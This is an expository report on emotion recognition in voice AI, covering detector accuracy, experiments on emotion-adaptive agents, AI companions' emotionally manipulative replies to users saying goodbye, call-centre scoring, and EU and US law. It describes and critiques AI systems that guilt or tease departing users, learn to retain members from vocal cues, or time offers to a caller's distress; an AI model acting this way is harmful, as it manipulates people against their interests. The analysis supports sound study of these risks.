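The example assumes that somebody knows which callers are angry. In practice, the 80% would come from a test against raters' labels, so the detector would be catching 80% of the people who sound angry to strangers. A higher benchmark score would mean that the software agreed more closely with the raters, but it wouldn't show that the raters were right. Even a perfect score on MSP-Podcast wouldn't answer the question Weidman and colleagues asked, on which human coders also did poorly. Answering it requires speakers' own reports of their emotions, collected in the setting where the company will use the system. Those reports contain errors too, since people misjudge or conceal their moods, but they are about the speaker's feelings rather than a listener's impression of them.

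Some uses depend only on the emotion that listeners perceive. A developer testing whether a synthetic voice sounds warm needs to predict listeners' impressions, and the voice has no feelings to misread. An actor or a trainee receptionist might also want to know how they come across. Emotion recognisers suit this work reasonably well, provided the developer checks their results against the judgements of people who resemble the intended audience.

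Small adjustments during a call are also defensible, because mistakes do little harm. If the clinic's system detects a shaky voice and asks "Are you sure? I could look for something sooner", a contented caller loses only a few seconds. Offering all 135 flagged callers a human agent could make sense too, if the company has enough agents and doesn't assume the other callers are calm. In both cases the system can let the caller correct it, and it doesn't need to tell her what she feels. Whether such adjustments give a system more influence over its users is a separate question.

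Averages over many calls can mislead, because individual errors don't always cancel out. If new headsets pushed the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12%, for example, the daily flags would rise from 135 to 154 even if callers were no angrier. Averages can be informative when the company regularly checks a sample of calls by asking the callers how they felt, and when the equipment and the mix of callers stay much the same.

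The evidence doesn't support making decisions about a particular person based on the sound of their voice. An employer shouldn't mark down a worker for sounding unenthusiastic or reject an applicant for sounding nervous, and an insurer shouldn't treat a tense voice as a sign of a false claim. These decisions require knowing what the speaker feels, and the insurance decision also requires knowing why. Critics have brought this objection into the law, most visibly in the European Union. Having a human review each flag would help only if the reviewer had evidence besides the voice, since a second listener may hear the same tension and make the same mistake.

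## Whether detecting emotion in real time adds influence

A voice that adjusts to each user's mood might influence people more than one that treats everyone alike, or it might do no better than one that is warm to everyone. Several experiments have found that people like machines that respond to their feelings, but very few have tested whether the machine has to identify those feelings correctly. The clearest test of persuasion found no overall gain.

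### The loop and its errors

Take the clinic's booking line again. A system that adapts to tone goes through four steps, over and over, during the call:

1. It measures the caller's voice, which is quiet and shaky.
2. It estimates her state, perhaps as "anxious 0.6, neutral 0.4".
3. It changes its reply, for instance by slowing down and offering an earlier appointment.
4. It listens to her answer and revises the estimate.

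Each step can go wrong. A bad phone connection can make a steady voice sound shaky, and a caller who is out of breath can sound anxious. Even a correct estimate can lead to a poor reply, since some anxious people just want to get off the phone. The fourth step can make an earlier mistake worse. If the slow, concerned voice annoys the caller and she answers sharply, the system may classify this as more distress and make its voice sound even more concerned. *Beyond Words* (2026) reports average mood ratings of 5.22 after people used one voice assistant persona and about 3.8 after they used two others. A system that tracks mood during a call is therefore partly measuring its own effect on the caller.

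A system can gain influence this way without identifying any emotion correctly. Suppose a gym's cancellation line has two replies, a free month and a sympathetic question, and developers train it to keep as many members as possible. Half the callers pause for a long time before they say "cancel". The free month keeps 20% of these callers and the question keeps 30%. The figures are reversed for everyone else. Giving everyone the same reply keeps 25% of callers, while choosing by the length of the pause keeps 30%. The callers who pause might be sad, speaking a second language, or looking for their membership number. The system gains five percentage points whatever the reason, and an auditor looking for an emotion label wouldn't find one.

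Real Life's *More Than a Feeling* similarly argues that emotion detection doesn't work but will push people to change their behaviour anyway. A system that can't identify emotions accurately could still learn which replies persuade people who sound a certain way.

### A car voice and a frustrating game

The best-known experiment on matching a voice to a mood comes from Clifford Nass, of the "computers are social actors" programme, and colleagues at Toyota. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005), 40 adults watched five minutes of film clips that were either happy or sad and disturbing. They then drove in a simulator, a PlayStation game projected on a large screen, while a "virtual passenger" made 36 remarks about things like a lighthouse and the width of the lanes. The passenger was a recording of a woman who sounded either energetic or subdued, and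 her words were the same for everyone.

Drivers whose mood matched the voice (happy drivers with an energetic voice, upset drivers with a subdued one) had fewer than half as many accidents as the others. They also talked to the voice more and felt more alert. Neither the driver's mood nor the voice had a significant effect on accidents by itself.

The accident result was at the threshold of statistical significance, with only ten people in each combination. Nobody drove in silence, so matching may have made people safer, or mismatching may have distracted them. The study also didn't test automatic emotion detection, because the experimenters knew which clips each driver had seen. Jonsson and colleagues concluded that cars should detect and adapt to emotion, but whether this would help depends on how accurate the detector is.

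Suppose drivers average 4 accidents with a voice that matches their mood and 10 with one that doesn't, and half of them are upset. Using one voice for everyone gives an average of 7. A detector that is right 90% of the time lowers this to 4.6. One that is right 55% of the time, about the accuracy of tone alone in Koch and colleagues' phone recordings, lowers it only to 6.7. If 80% of drivers are in a good mood, using an energetic voice for everyone gives an average of 5.2, while the weaker detector still gives 6.7.

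The other early experiment, *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999), used text. Seventy people played a computer game, and half of them suffered fake delays that froze their character while the clock kept running. The computer then asked about the game in one of three ways. It ignored their feelings, let them vent, or asked how frustrated they were and responded with sympathy and an apology. Everyone then had to play a deliberately boring game for three more minutes and could continue for up to 20.

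People who got sympathy played longer than those in either of the other groups. Klein and colleagues took this as a sign that the players' frustration had eased. A games company might see offering sympathy as a cheap way to keep people playing a boring game that had just annoyed them. Klein and colleagues discuss possible misuse in the full version of the paper, published in 2002.

This computer also asked people about their frustration instead of detecting it. It let them correct its understanding ("Is that about right?"), which most detectors don't. Sympathy also prolonged play among people who'd had no delays, so its effect may not have depended on frustration. Nobody received sympathy meant for a different level of frustration, so the experiment can't show whether fitting the reply to the person mattered.

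### Tests of emotion-adaptive agents in 2025 and 2026

*Reading the Mood Behind Words* (Jeong, Na and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of detecting emotion from tone. Thirty South Korean undergraduates wore virtual-reality headsets and spoke to a humanlike character. In one version, a recogniser labelled each sentence happy, sad, angry or neutral from its sound, and the language model received the label along with the transcript. In the other, the model received only the transcript. The character's voice and appearance were the same in both. Every participant spoke 12 scripted lines to each version in an acted emotion.

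The version with the recogniser scored higher on rapport, engagement and human-likeness. People said they'd be more willing to use it again, and 28 of the 30 preferred it. Yet the recogniser correctly identified only 19.3% of angry speech, misreading about three of the four angry lines each person spoke. It identified over 90% of happy and sad speech, which may have been enough to produce the higher ratings.

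But the version with labels also used sympathetic phrases and exclamations that the other often left out, so people may have preferred the sympathy itself. A version that sympathised at random would have helped to settle this. The participants were also acting, so they could easily notice when the character responded to the emotion they had just performed. Jeong and colleagues did not measure persuasion.

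*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) measured whether detecting emotion in real time adds influence. A small robot called NAO talked to Italian university students for 15 to 20 minutes about sleep and coffee during exam periods. It followed a neutral script with one group, and with the other it chose among eight versions of each line based on the emotion it detected in the student's last answer. It detected emotion from a transcript of what the students said, so their tone of voice did not affect its choice.

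Adapting to emotion made no overall difference to how far students came to agree with the robot or how much they disclosed. Students did attribute more of a mind to the adaptive robot and rated it higher on a scale of understanding and trust, so this is another case of trust rising without persuasion. However, the adaptive robot had coloured lights in its eyes and the neutral one's were off, which may have affected the ratings. Several of the published p-values also don't match the test statistics beside them, so the smaller differences are doubtful.

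The researchers analysed 34 of the 42 students. They left out three conversations in which the robot had matched the student's emotion badly, which should have favoured the adaptive robot. But with groups of 19 and 15, they could reliably detect only a very large persuasion effect, close to a full standard deviation.

Other recent tests mostly measure liking, and the results below don't show that anyone relied on the machine more. In *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025), 82% of participants reported more rapport with an animated character that reflected emotions read from their brain and body signals than with a neutral one. In *Listening and Mirroring* (2026), 20 people met four versions of a virtual-reality counsellor. Attentive wording significantly changed how they perceived it (p = 0.028), while mimicking their behaviour did not (p = 0.125). In the test of *Sympatheia* (2026), an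 emotionally adaptive voice assistant, listeners were told how the user felt, heard recorded replies and judged how well each one fitted.

### Emotional appeals at the goodbye

The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from a study of text chat that involved no emotion detection. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly with characters on six popular apps and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellness product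 called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a polite farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After the teaser "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages. The other four manipulative replies kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. In a second experiment, the teaser worked equally well whether people had chatted for 5 minutes or 15, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

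People stayed because the teaser made them curious or because the more forceful replies made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among those who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to come back after 8 pm. This politeness is consistent with Reeves and Nass's finding that people are polite to computers.

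In the last experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they'd be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing reply raised the average rating from 46 to 74 out of 100. The teaser had no significant effect, even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to find manipulation would therefore miss the teaser, which was the tactic that worked best.

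These experiments show that a well-timed message can prolong use, at least by a minute or so. They varied the message but not its timing, so they can't show how much the timing added. A goodbye is also a much clearer signal than a tone of voice. A voice system might try to respond earlier, when users' answers get shorter and flatter, but it would then also respond to people who were merely tired.

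### What people think of being read

Call-centre workers have more experience of emotion-detection software than almost anyone else. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in the UK and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices recorded constantly, typically with sentiment analysis. The representatives said the resulting scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%.

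Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation. Managers and software suppliers usually told them that the system analysed only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that it also scored tone and might penalise accents or neurodiverse staff. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Union representatives are more likely to hear from people with grievances, so these interviews may make workers' opinion of the software look worse than it is. The interviews also don't cover customers, whose voices are on the same recordings.

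*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many expected it to measure their feelings objectively. That is too much confidence, and it gives such systems another way to influence people. A caller who hears "You sound anxious" from a system she believes to be objective may conclude that she is anxious.

Researchers have not yet established whether people trust a system less when they know it detects emotion. The workers' distrust has a lot to do with pay and secrecy, which users of a voice assistant don't face in the same way. Jeong and colleagues' students had practised performing emotions for the machine, so they could probably guess what it was listening for, and they liked it more. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same adaptive voice and tell only one that it analyses tone.

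### Calming a caller and timing an offer

The same emotion detector can serve very different purposes. If a caller to an insurance line sounds distressed after a car crash, the system can make it easier for her to do what she called to do by slowing down, asking one question at a time and offering to call back the next day. It could also, in an equally gentle voice, use her distress to get her to accept a quick, low settlement that she might refuse when calm.

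One useful test is whether the caller would still accept the adjustment if she knew what triggered it and why. Most people wouldn't mind hearing "I slowed down because you sounded upset", but few would accept "I made the offer now because you sounded upset". Secrecy is therefore a warning sign. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) describes a language model instructed to steer the conversation towards topics likely to trigger a chosen emotion, and never to name that emotion. That may be acceptable in a study with volunteers, but a shop that did it to customers would fail the test.

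Calming people can also harm them. An angry caller who is owed a refund may need some of that anger to keep asking for it, and a soothing voice could leave him satisfied without the money. It isn't clear that the voice should match his mood instead. In *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (2025), which swapped the roles of user and assistant, people mostly responded neutrally to anger, sadness and fear, probably to calm things down. A company can check the effect of its soothing voice by counting how many valid claims callers still pursue, as well as measuring how callers feel when they hang up.

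### An experiment that would isolate detection

The missing experiment would use the same voice with two groups of callers. The system would respond to each caller's own tone in the first group, and to emotion labels recorded from a different caller in the second. Both groups would get the same amount of sympathy and slower speech, but only the first would get them at the right moments.

Scrambled feedback could do harm, which would make true feedback look better than it is. The nearest existing study suggests that scrambled feedback would reduce trust. *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (Cramer, Goddijn and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 133 people about videos of a robot whose empathy was accurate, inaccurate or absent, and trust fell when the empathy didn't fit the person's feelings. The experiment therefore needs a third group that hears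 a steadily warm voice with no emotion detection. If true feedback beats scrambled feedback but not steady warmth, the difference comes from the harm done by scrambled feedback, not from a benefit of detection. A fourth group, whose system detects emotion from the transcript alone, would show how much is gained by also analyzing tone of voice.

A speech-to-speech model has no emotion labels for researchers to scramble. They could instead convert each caller's speech into the same words in a flat voice before it reaches the model. The model's own voice would stay as expressive as before.

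The outcomes should include whether people follow good and bad advice, what they buy, and whether they still agree with their choice a week later. If opinions varied as much as in the tram-line example, finding a 3-point advantage for true feedback would take about 700 people in each group, whereas Jeong and colleagues had 30 people in total.

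## European law on emotion inference and talking machines

The main European law on machines that infer emotion is the AI Act, a European Union regulation that came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules on emotion cover only systems that detect feelings. The Act does not stop a synthetic voice from laughing, hesitating or sounding concerned, but people must be able to tell that it is a machine, and nobody may use it to manipulate them harmfully.

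Most duties fall on either the provider, which develops a system and releases it under its own name, or the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a clinic buys its booking line from a software company, the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

| Provision | Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
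| Article 5(1)(f) | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Article 50(1) | Disclosure that a system is AI | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 50(3) | Notice of emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Annex III, point 1(c) | High-risk duties for other emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum fines for banned practices. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €70 million for breaking a ban and up to €30 million for the other breaches. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

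### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that technical processing extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which include the voice. Unlike EU data protection law, it doesn't require that the data can identify a person uniquely, so a call centre can't avoid the definition by keeping its callers anonymous.

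The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the definition with examples. Inferring emotion from the rhythm of someone's typing counts, but inferring it from the typed words does not. A chatbot that infers that a customer is annoyed from the message "this is the third time I've written" is therefore outside the definition. The same reasoning should exclude a phone system that infers emotion only from a transcript, though the Commission's example mentions only typed text.

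This exempts the analysis of words, which may be the more accurate method. In the phone recordings that Koch and colleagues analysed, people's words predicted their moods much better than their tone did. A better argument for the exemption is that people choose their words more deliberately than their tone, so analysing tone is more intrusive.

The Commission reads "emotion" broadly, and a company can't avoid the definition by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system that detects drowsiness in a driver is outside the definition.

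The draft also distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring the feeling behind it, and only the inference counts as emotion recognition. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, which isn't emotion recognition unless the software also concludes from the smiles that they are happy. The same distinction applies to raised voices and whispers, so software that detects a caller's voice getting louder isn't recognising emotion unless it concludes from this that the caller is angry.

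This fits the evidence that expressions and feelings are only loosely connected. But an employer that counts smiles presumably wants its staff to look happy, and a newsreader who loses a bonus for smiling too little may not care that the software didn't infer her mood.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, cites doubts about the scientific basis of these systems, since emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can't easily refuse to let an employer analyse her voice, and a pupil has even less choice.

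The scientific doubts apply just as much in a shop or a police station, so only the imbalance of power could explain why the ban covers only work and education. Even that explanation is weak, since people have little power over the police either.

### High-risk duties and the Digital Omnibus

Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is generally high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider has to assess and reduce their risks, make sure they perform accurately and as intended, and allow for human oversight.

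These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. After delays in preparing for them, the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which Niestadt (2026) describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

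The official reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

For some products the delay could last much longer than 16 months. If a system is on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before then also exempts later units of the same model. A company could release an emotion detector in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Voice products change often, which limits this advantage, but the rule gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August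 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Notice that software is judging emotion

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain that deployers must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. The notice can be spoken, written or a standard icon, as long as it is clear and accessible to people with disabilities.

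A company must tell callers about the software whether it analyses their voices live or from recordings later. "We use software that estimates your mood from your voice" would probably be enough. "Calls may be recorded for training" probably wouldn't, because it doesn't mention emotion. The AI Act doesn't require the deployer to explain why it uses the system, though data protection law may. Telling callers about a banned use doesn't make it legal.

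Companies must tell callers that software is judging their emotions, but the AI Act's accompanying requirement that providers show the judgments are accurate has been postponed to December 2027. Some callers may take the notice as a sign that the software works, since many people in the 2018 survey on emotion tracking expected objective measurements.

### Disclosing that a voice is a machine

Article 50(1) requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission lists calibrated trust as one of the aims. For phone calls, it recommends a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone isn't enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant". By that standard, Google Duplex's 2018 opening, "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant", might not be clear enough. An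 agent that phones people on someone's behalf should also disclose whom it represents.

Providers don't have to disclose what is already obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. The exception is harder to use when the voice sounds human or when the public audience includes children or older people.

A single notice is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are probably necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice, complaints, and companions that users may become attached to. The system must also disclose that it is AI if someone asks or seems confused.

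The pharmacy line would therefore probably need to remind callers that they are talking to a machine. This might not protect the woman asking about ibuprofen, since disclosure didn't detectably reduce the truck drivers' interest in loads. Even if she knows she is talking to a machine, she still needs to know whether its answer is right.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether or not they detect emotion. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The provider or deployer need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour.

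An insurance line that waits until a caller sounds distressed and then offers a quick, low settlement might meet these conditions if it costs the caller thousands of euros. The gym's cancellation line, which learned to use the length of members' pauses to retain more of them, probably wouldn't, because an unwanted month or two of membership is hardly significant harm. The teaser that kept people chatting to a companion for another minute and a half seems even further from the threshold. Consumer law may still apply to such cases, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading actions and omissions.

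The ban is also hard to enforce in individual cases. The woman with the low settlement can't show what she would have accepted from a neutral voice. The company might be able to if it had randomly assigned voices to callers to find out which produced the cheapest settlements, and that experiment could then be the best evidence against it.

### A call centre that scores its staff

Suppose a call centre in Lyon buys software that scores its agents' voices for anger and enthusiasm, and bases their bonuses partly on the scores. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans this, even if the call centre tells the agents about it, because the software infers emotions from biometric data in a workplace and setting bonuses is not a medical or safety reason.

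The supplier might reply that its software analyses only the technical content of calls, which is what managers and suppliers usually told the workers in Pannini and Benassi's research. If that is true, the ban doesn't apply, because a program that checks a transcript for the required greeting isn't recognising emotion from a voice. It could still be high-risk under a different heading. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines' high-risk category includes systems that monitor workers' performance or influence their pay.

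The agents may therefore be unable to distinguish a banned system from a permitted one. Someone whose score drops from 80 to 65 can't tell whether she lost points for her tone or for a missing sentence.

### The same software on customers

The ban doesn't apply if the call centre scores its customers' voices instead, because customers aren't its workers or students. The European Commission's draft gives nearly the same example, and classes software as high-risk if it analyses tone, pitch and volume to measure satisfaction or to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. The company must notify callers now. The high-risk duties apply from December 2027, unless the system was on the market before then and hasn't changed significantly since.

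Those duties won't settle whether the software reads emotion correctly, because a provider can still test it against raters' labels.

Because a phone call has two speakers, the company has to keep its agents' voices out of the analysis. This is easy if it records each side separately and harder if it has a single mixed recording. The company may also be tempted to judge agents by their customers' emotions, for instance by cutting the bonus of anyone whose callers often sound angry at the end. It isn't clear that the workplace ban applies in that case, because the software infers the customers' emotions and not the agent's, though the result for the agent could be much the same as if it had inferred their own.

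### A general assistant that responds to tone

The law is least clear about speech-to-speech models, because an assistant built on one can respond to the clinic caller's shaky voice without labelling her "anxious".

On a narrow reading, the assistant isn't an emotion recognition system, because its purpose is to hold a conversation and book an appointment, and its sensitivity to tone is a by-product of training. On a broad reading, it is one even without a visible label, because it can't respond suitably to distress without inferring it in some form. Most of the draft's examples produce an identifiable result, such as a satisfaction level or a warning about aggression, which gives some support to the narrow reading. But the draft also covers systems that learn from data how to detect emotions, which could describe a speech-to-speech model.

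The European Commission doesn't classify language-based AI companions as high-risk in themselves, but it accepts that some might be intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls, which would make them high-risk.

Which rules apply then depends on what the provider intends, and the main evidence of that is what it publishes. As ADVANT Nctm explains, the intended purpose includes what a provider states in its instructions and advertising. A general clause excluding high-risk uses doesn't help if the provider's own examples promote them. Google claimed in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Flash that the model understood users' emotional expressions and responded appropriately, which sounds a lot like inferring emotions from a voice. OpenAI mentions pauses and interruptions on its launch pages for GPT-Live but makes no such claim. Two assistants that behave identically could therefore fall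 under different rules, and a cautious company might respond by rewriting its website without changing the model.

If an authority tested the model with the same words in different tones, it would still have to interpret the results. An assistant that asks a quiet caller "are you upset?" seems to have inferred a feeling, while one that whispers back may not have inferred anything about the caller's feelings.

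If the broad reading made an ordinary assistant an emotion recognition system, the workplace ban could stop people from using it in offices, and schools might have to give up voice tutors that respond gently to a frustrated pupil. The definition also includes intentions, so read literally it might cover software that judges from a speaker's voice whether they intend to continue. Every voice assistant has to judge this somehow. Lawmakers presumably didn't mean to regulate turn-taking, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

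The Commission published its draft high-risk guidelines on 19 May 2026. In late July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described them as a draft, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed the final version as yet to come. No final version appears to have followed by early December. Companies already have to comply with Article 50(3), but the July guidelines on notice refer them to the high-risk guidelines for the meaning of "emotion recognition system". In the meantime, companies can work from the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices, which also explain emotion recognition. Even final guidelines wouldn't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

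If the definition covers voice assistants, the EU's AI Office will decide many of the important cases. The Digital Omnibus gives it sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT's voice mode and Google's Gemini Live. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and fine the provider. A clinic that builds its own booking line on OpenAI's model would normally answer to a national authority.

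### Too narrow or too broad

Critics who find the ban too narrow object mainly that it protects too few people. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for uses such as health. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have extended the ban to policing and border control, but the final Act left them out.

As a result, the AI Act doesn't ban police body cameras that flag people as aggressive from their posture, movement and face. The draft lists them as high-risk, but other EU or national laws may still forbid them. Annex III also lists lie detectors and similar tools for migration and border control as high-risk. Police can use emotion recognition to investigate crimes without telling the people they analyse, if the law permits it and includes safeguards.

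The argument for limiting the ban to work and education is that customers can usually hang up and choose another company. This is reasonable for customers of a clothes shop, much less so for someone whose insurer is handling her claim, and not at all for an asylum seeker. If the imbalance of power justifies the ban in an office, it justifies a ban at the border at least as well. Even if police and border guards have more important aims than an employer, as defenders could argue, that is no reason to use a tool that may not work, and a mistake there can harm someone much more than losing a bonus would.

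The opposite complaint is that the definition may cover ordinary assistants and make harmless features expensive. Mills reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Google can easily afford that, but a small company whose booking line slows its speech for nervous callers might remove the feature. Its callers would then lose the slower speech without gaining much protection.

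Reactions to the Digital Omnibus as a whole were split in the same way. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer group BEUC thought the deal weakened important protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity to simplify the rules further.

The objection about voice assistants would be easier to fix than the one about police and borders, because extending the ban to police and border control would take new legislation. For voice assistants, the final guidelines could exclude systems that adjust their delivery during a conversation but don't store, report or act on a judgment about the speaker's feelings. That would exempt the booking line and still cover the call centre's scores. The exclusion would also need a limit for sales, because a system can use a caller's distress to time an offer without recording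 it.

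## Law on emotion inference and humanlike AI outside the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers emotion inference, AI disclosure and manipulation in one law. Governments elsewhere have mostly regulated them one at a time. Some rules restrict emotion inference, while others address how humanlike a machine seems or the emotional bond people form with it. An expressive voice interface that does not infer anyone's mood falls outside the first group of rules but can still be subject to the others.

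| Rule | Target | Applies from | Covers an expressive voice that infers no emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1883 | Inference of workers' emotions | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois biometric law | Collection of voiceprints | 2008 | Only if the system takes a voiceprint |
| UK data protection law | Use of personal data | In force | Only its use of the caller's data |
| US robocall rules | Artificial voices in outgoing calls | February 2024 for AI voices | Yes, if it makes the call |
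| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Yes, if it can sustain a relationship |
| New York companion law | Companion chatbots | November 2025 | Yes, if it simulates a relationship |
| California SB 1119 | Children's companion chatbots | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Yes, for child users |
| China's interim measures | Continuous emotional interaction | 15 July 2026 | Yes, if it offers such interaction |
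| China's humanoid robot draft | Humanlike robots | Not yet in force | Yes, but only in a robot |

### California's ban on reading workers' emotions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". It also bans the collection of neural data. The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

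California's ban is broader than the EU's in one respect. The EU definition requires biometric data, so it excludes software that infers mood from typed words and probably from transcripts. California's definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications or behaviour, unless a person is observing them directly. A Californian call centre therefore couldn't avoid the ban by transcribing its agents' speech and scoring the words for enthusiasm.

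The wording might also bar managers from judging call-center agents by their callers' moods, while European law is unclear on whether they may. The tool must be used by an employer on employees, but the emotion only has to be "an individual's". Software that records both sides of a call and lowers the agent's score when the customer sounds angry could fit that description. But a court might decide that "an individual" means the employee, since the law is about surveillance of workers.

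The safety exception could weaken the ban considerably. In April the bill allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool didn't use AI to infer emotions, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed version dropped that condition, and nothing in its main section prohibits using a tool "to ensure safety". An employer could argue that software meant to detect rage in warehouse workers' voices prevents fights. The committee's analysis had described emotion inference and several other practices as "scientifically questionable", and using emotion inference for safety doesn't make it more accurate.

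Another exception covers aircraft development and work on national security, military, space or defence products. It applies only when the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't specify whether each worker or each call counts as a violation. For a call centre where 200 agents each handle 40 calls a day, the maximum would be $100,000 if each agent counts once, or $4 million for a single day if each call counts.

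California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the ban. The earlier versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators removed a clause that would have let employees sue. The signed text still mentions an employee recovering the penalty, so workers' rights here are not entirely clear. The law also doesn't require employers to tell workers that software is scoring their tone, so workers may never find out.

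A second law could help workers who get low scores from legal software. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. When an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. If the complaint is about an agent's attitude, corroboration should require more than having a second person listen to the same tone of voice.

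AB 1883 probably doesn't affect an office assistant that speaks gently to a stressed employee, even if the model detects the stress in some form. The ban applies when an employer uses a tool in order to recognise or infer emotion, so the employer's purpose seems to matter more than how the developer advertises the tool. An employer who asked the same assistant for a weekly list of people who sounded stressed would break the law.

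### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to inform people in writing and get their written consent before collecting a voiceprint, which is generally understood as a record of vocal features that can identify a speaker. The act doesn't mention emotion. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the rules negligently and $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. In 2024 legislators limited each person to one award when a company collects the same data repeatedly.

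The pitch and loudness of a single sentence don't necessarily identify the speaker. A company that measures them, estimates the caller's mood and discards the measurements can argue that it never took a voiceprint. But what counts as a voiceprint is uncertain even for systems that only take orders. In 2022 a federal judge let a customer's claim over McDonald's automated drive-through proceed because it was plausible that the software had collected a voiceprint when it analysed his speech. The judge did not decide whether McDonald's had broken the law.

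Judging a caller's mood by comparing their voice with how they usually sound may be more accurate, but it carries more legal risk. The system has to store a profile of each person's voice, and that profile may well be a voiceprint.

### The British regulator's warning

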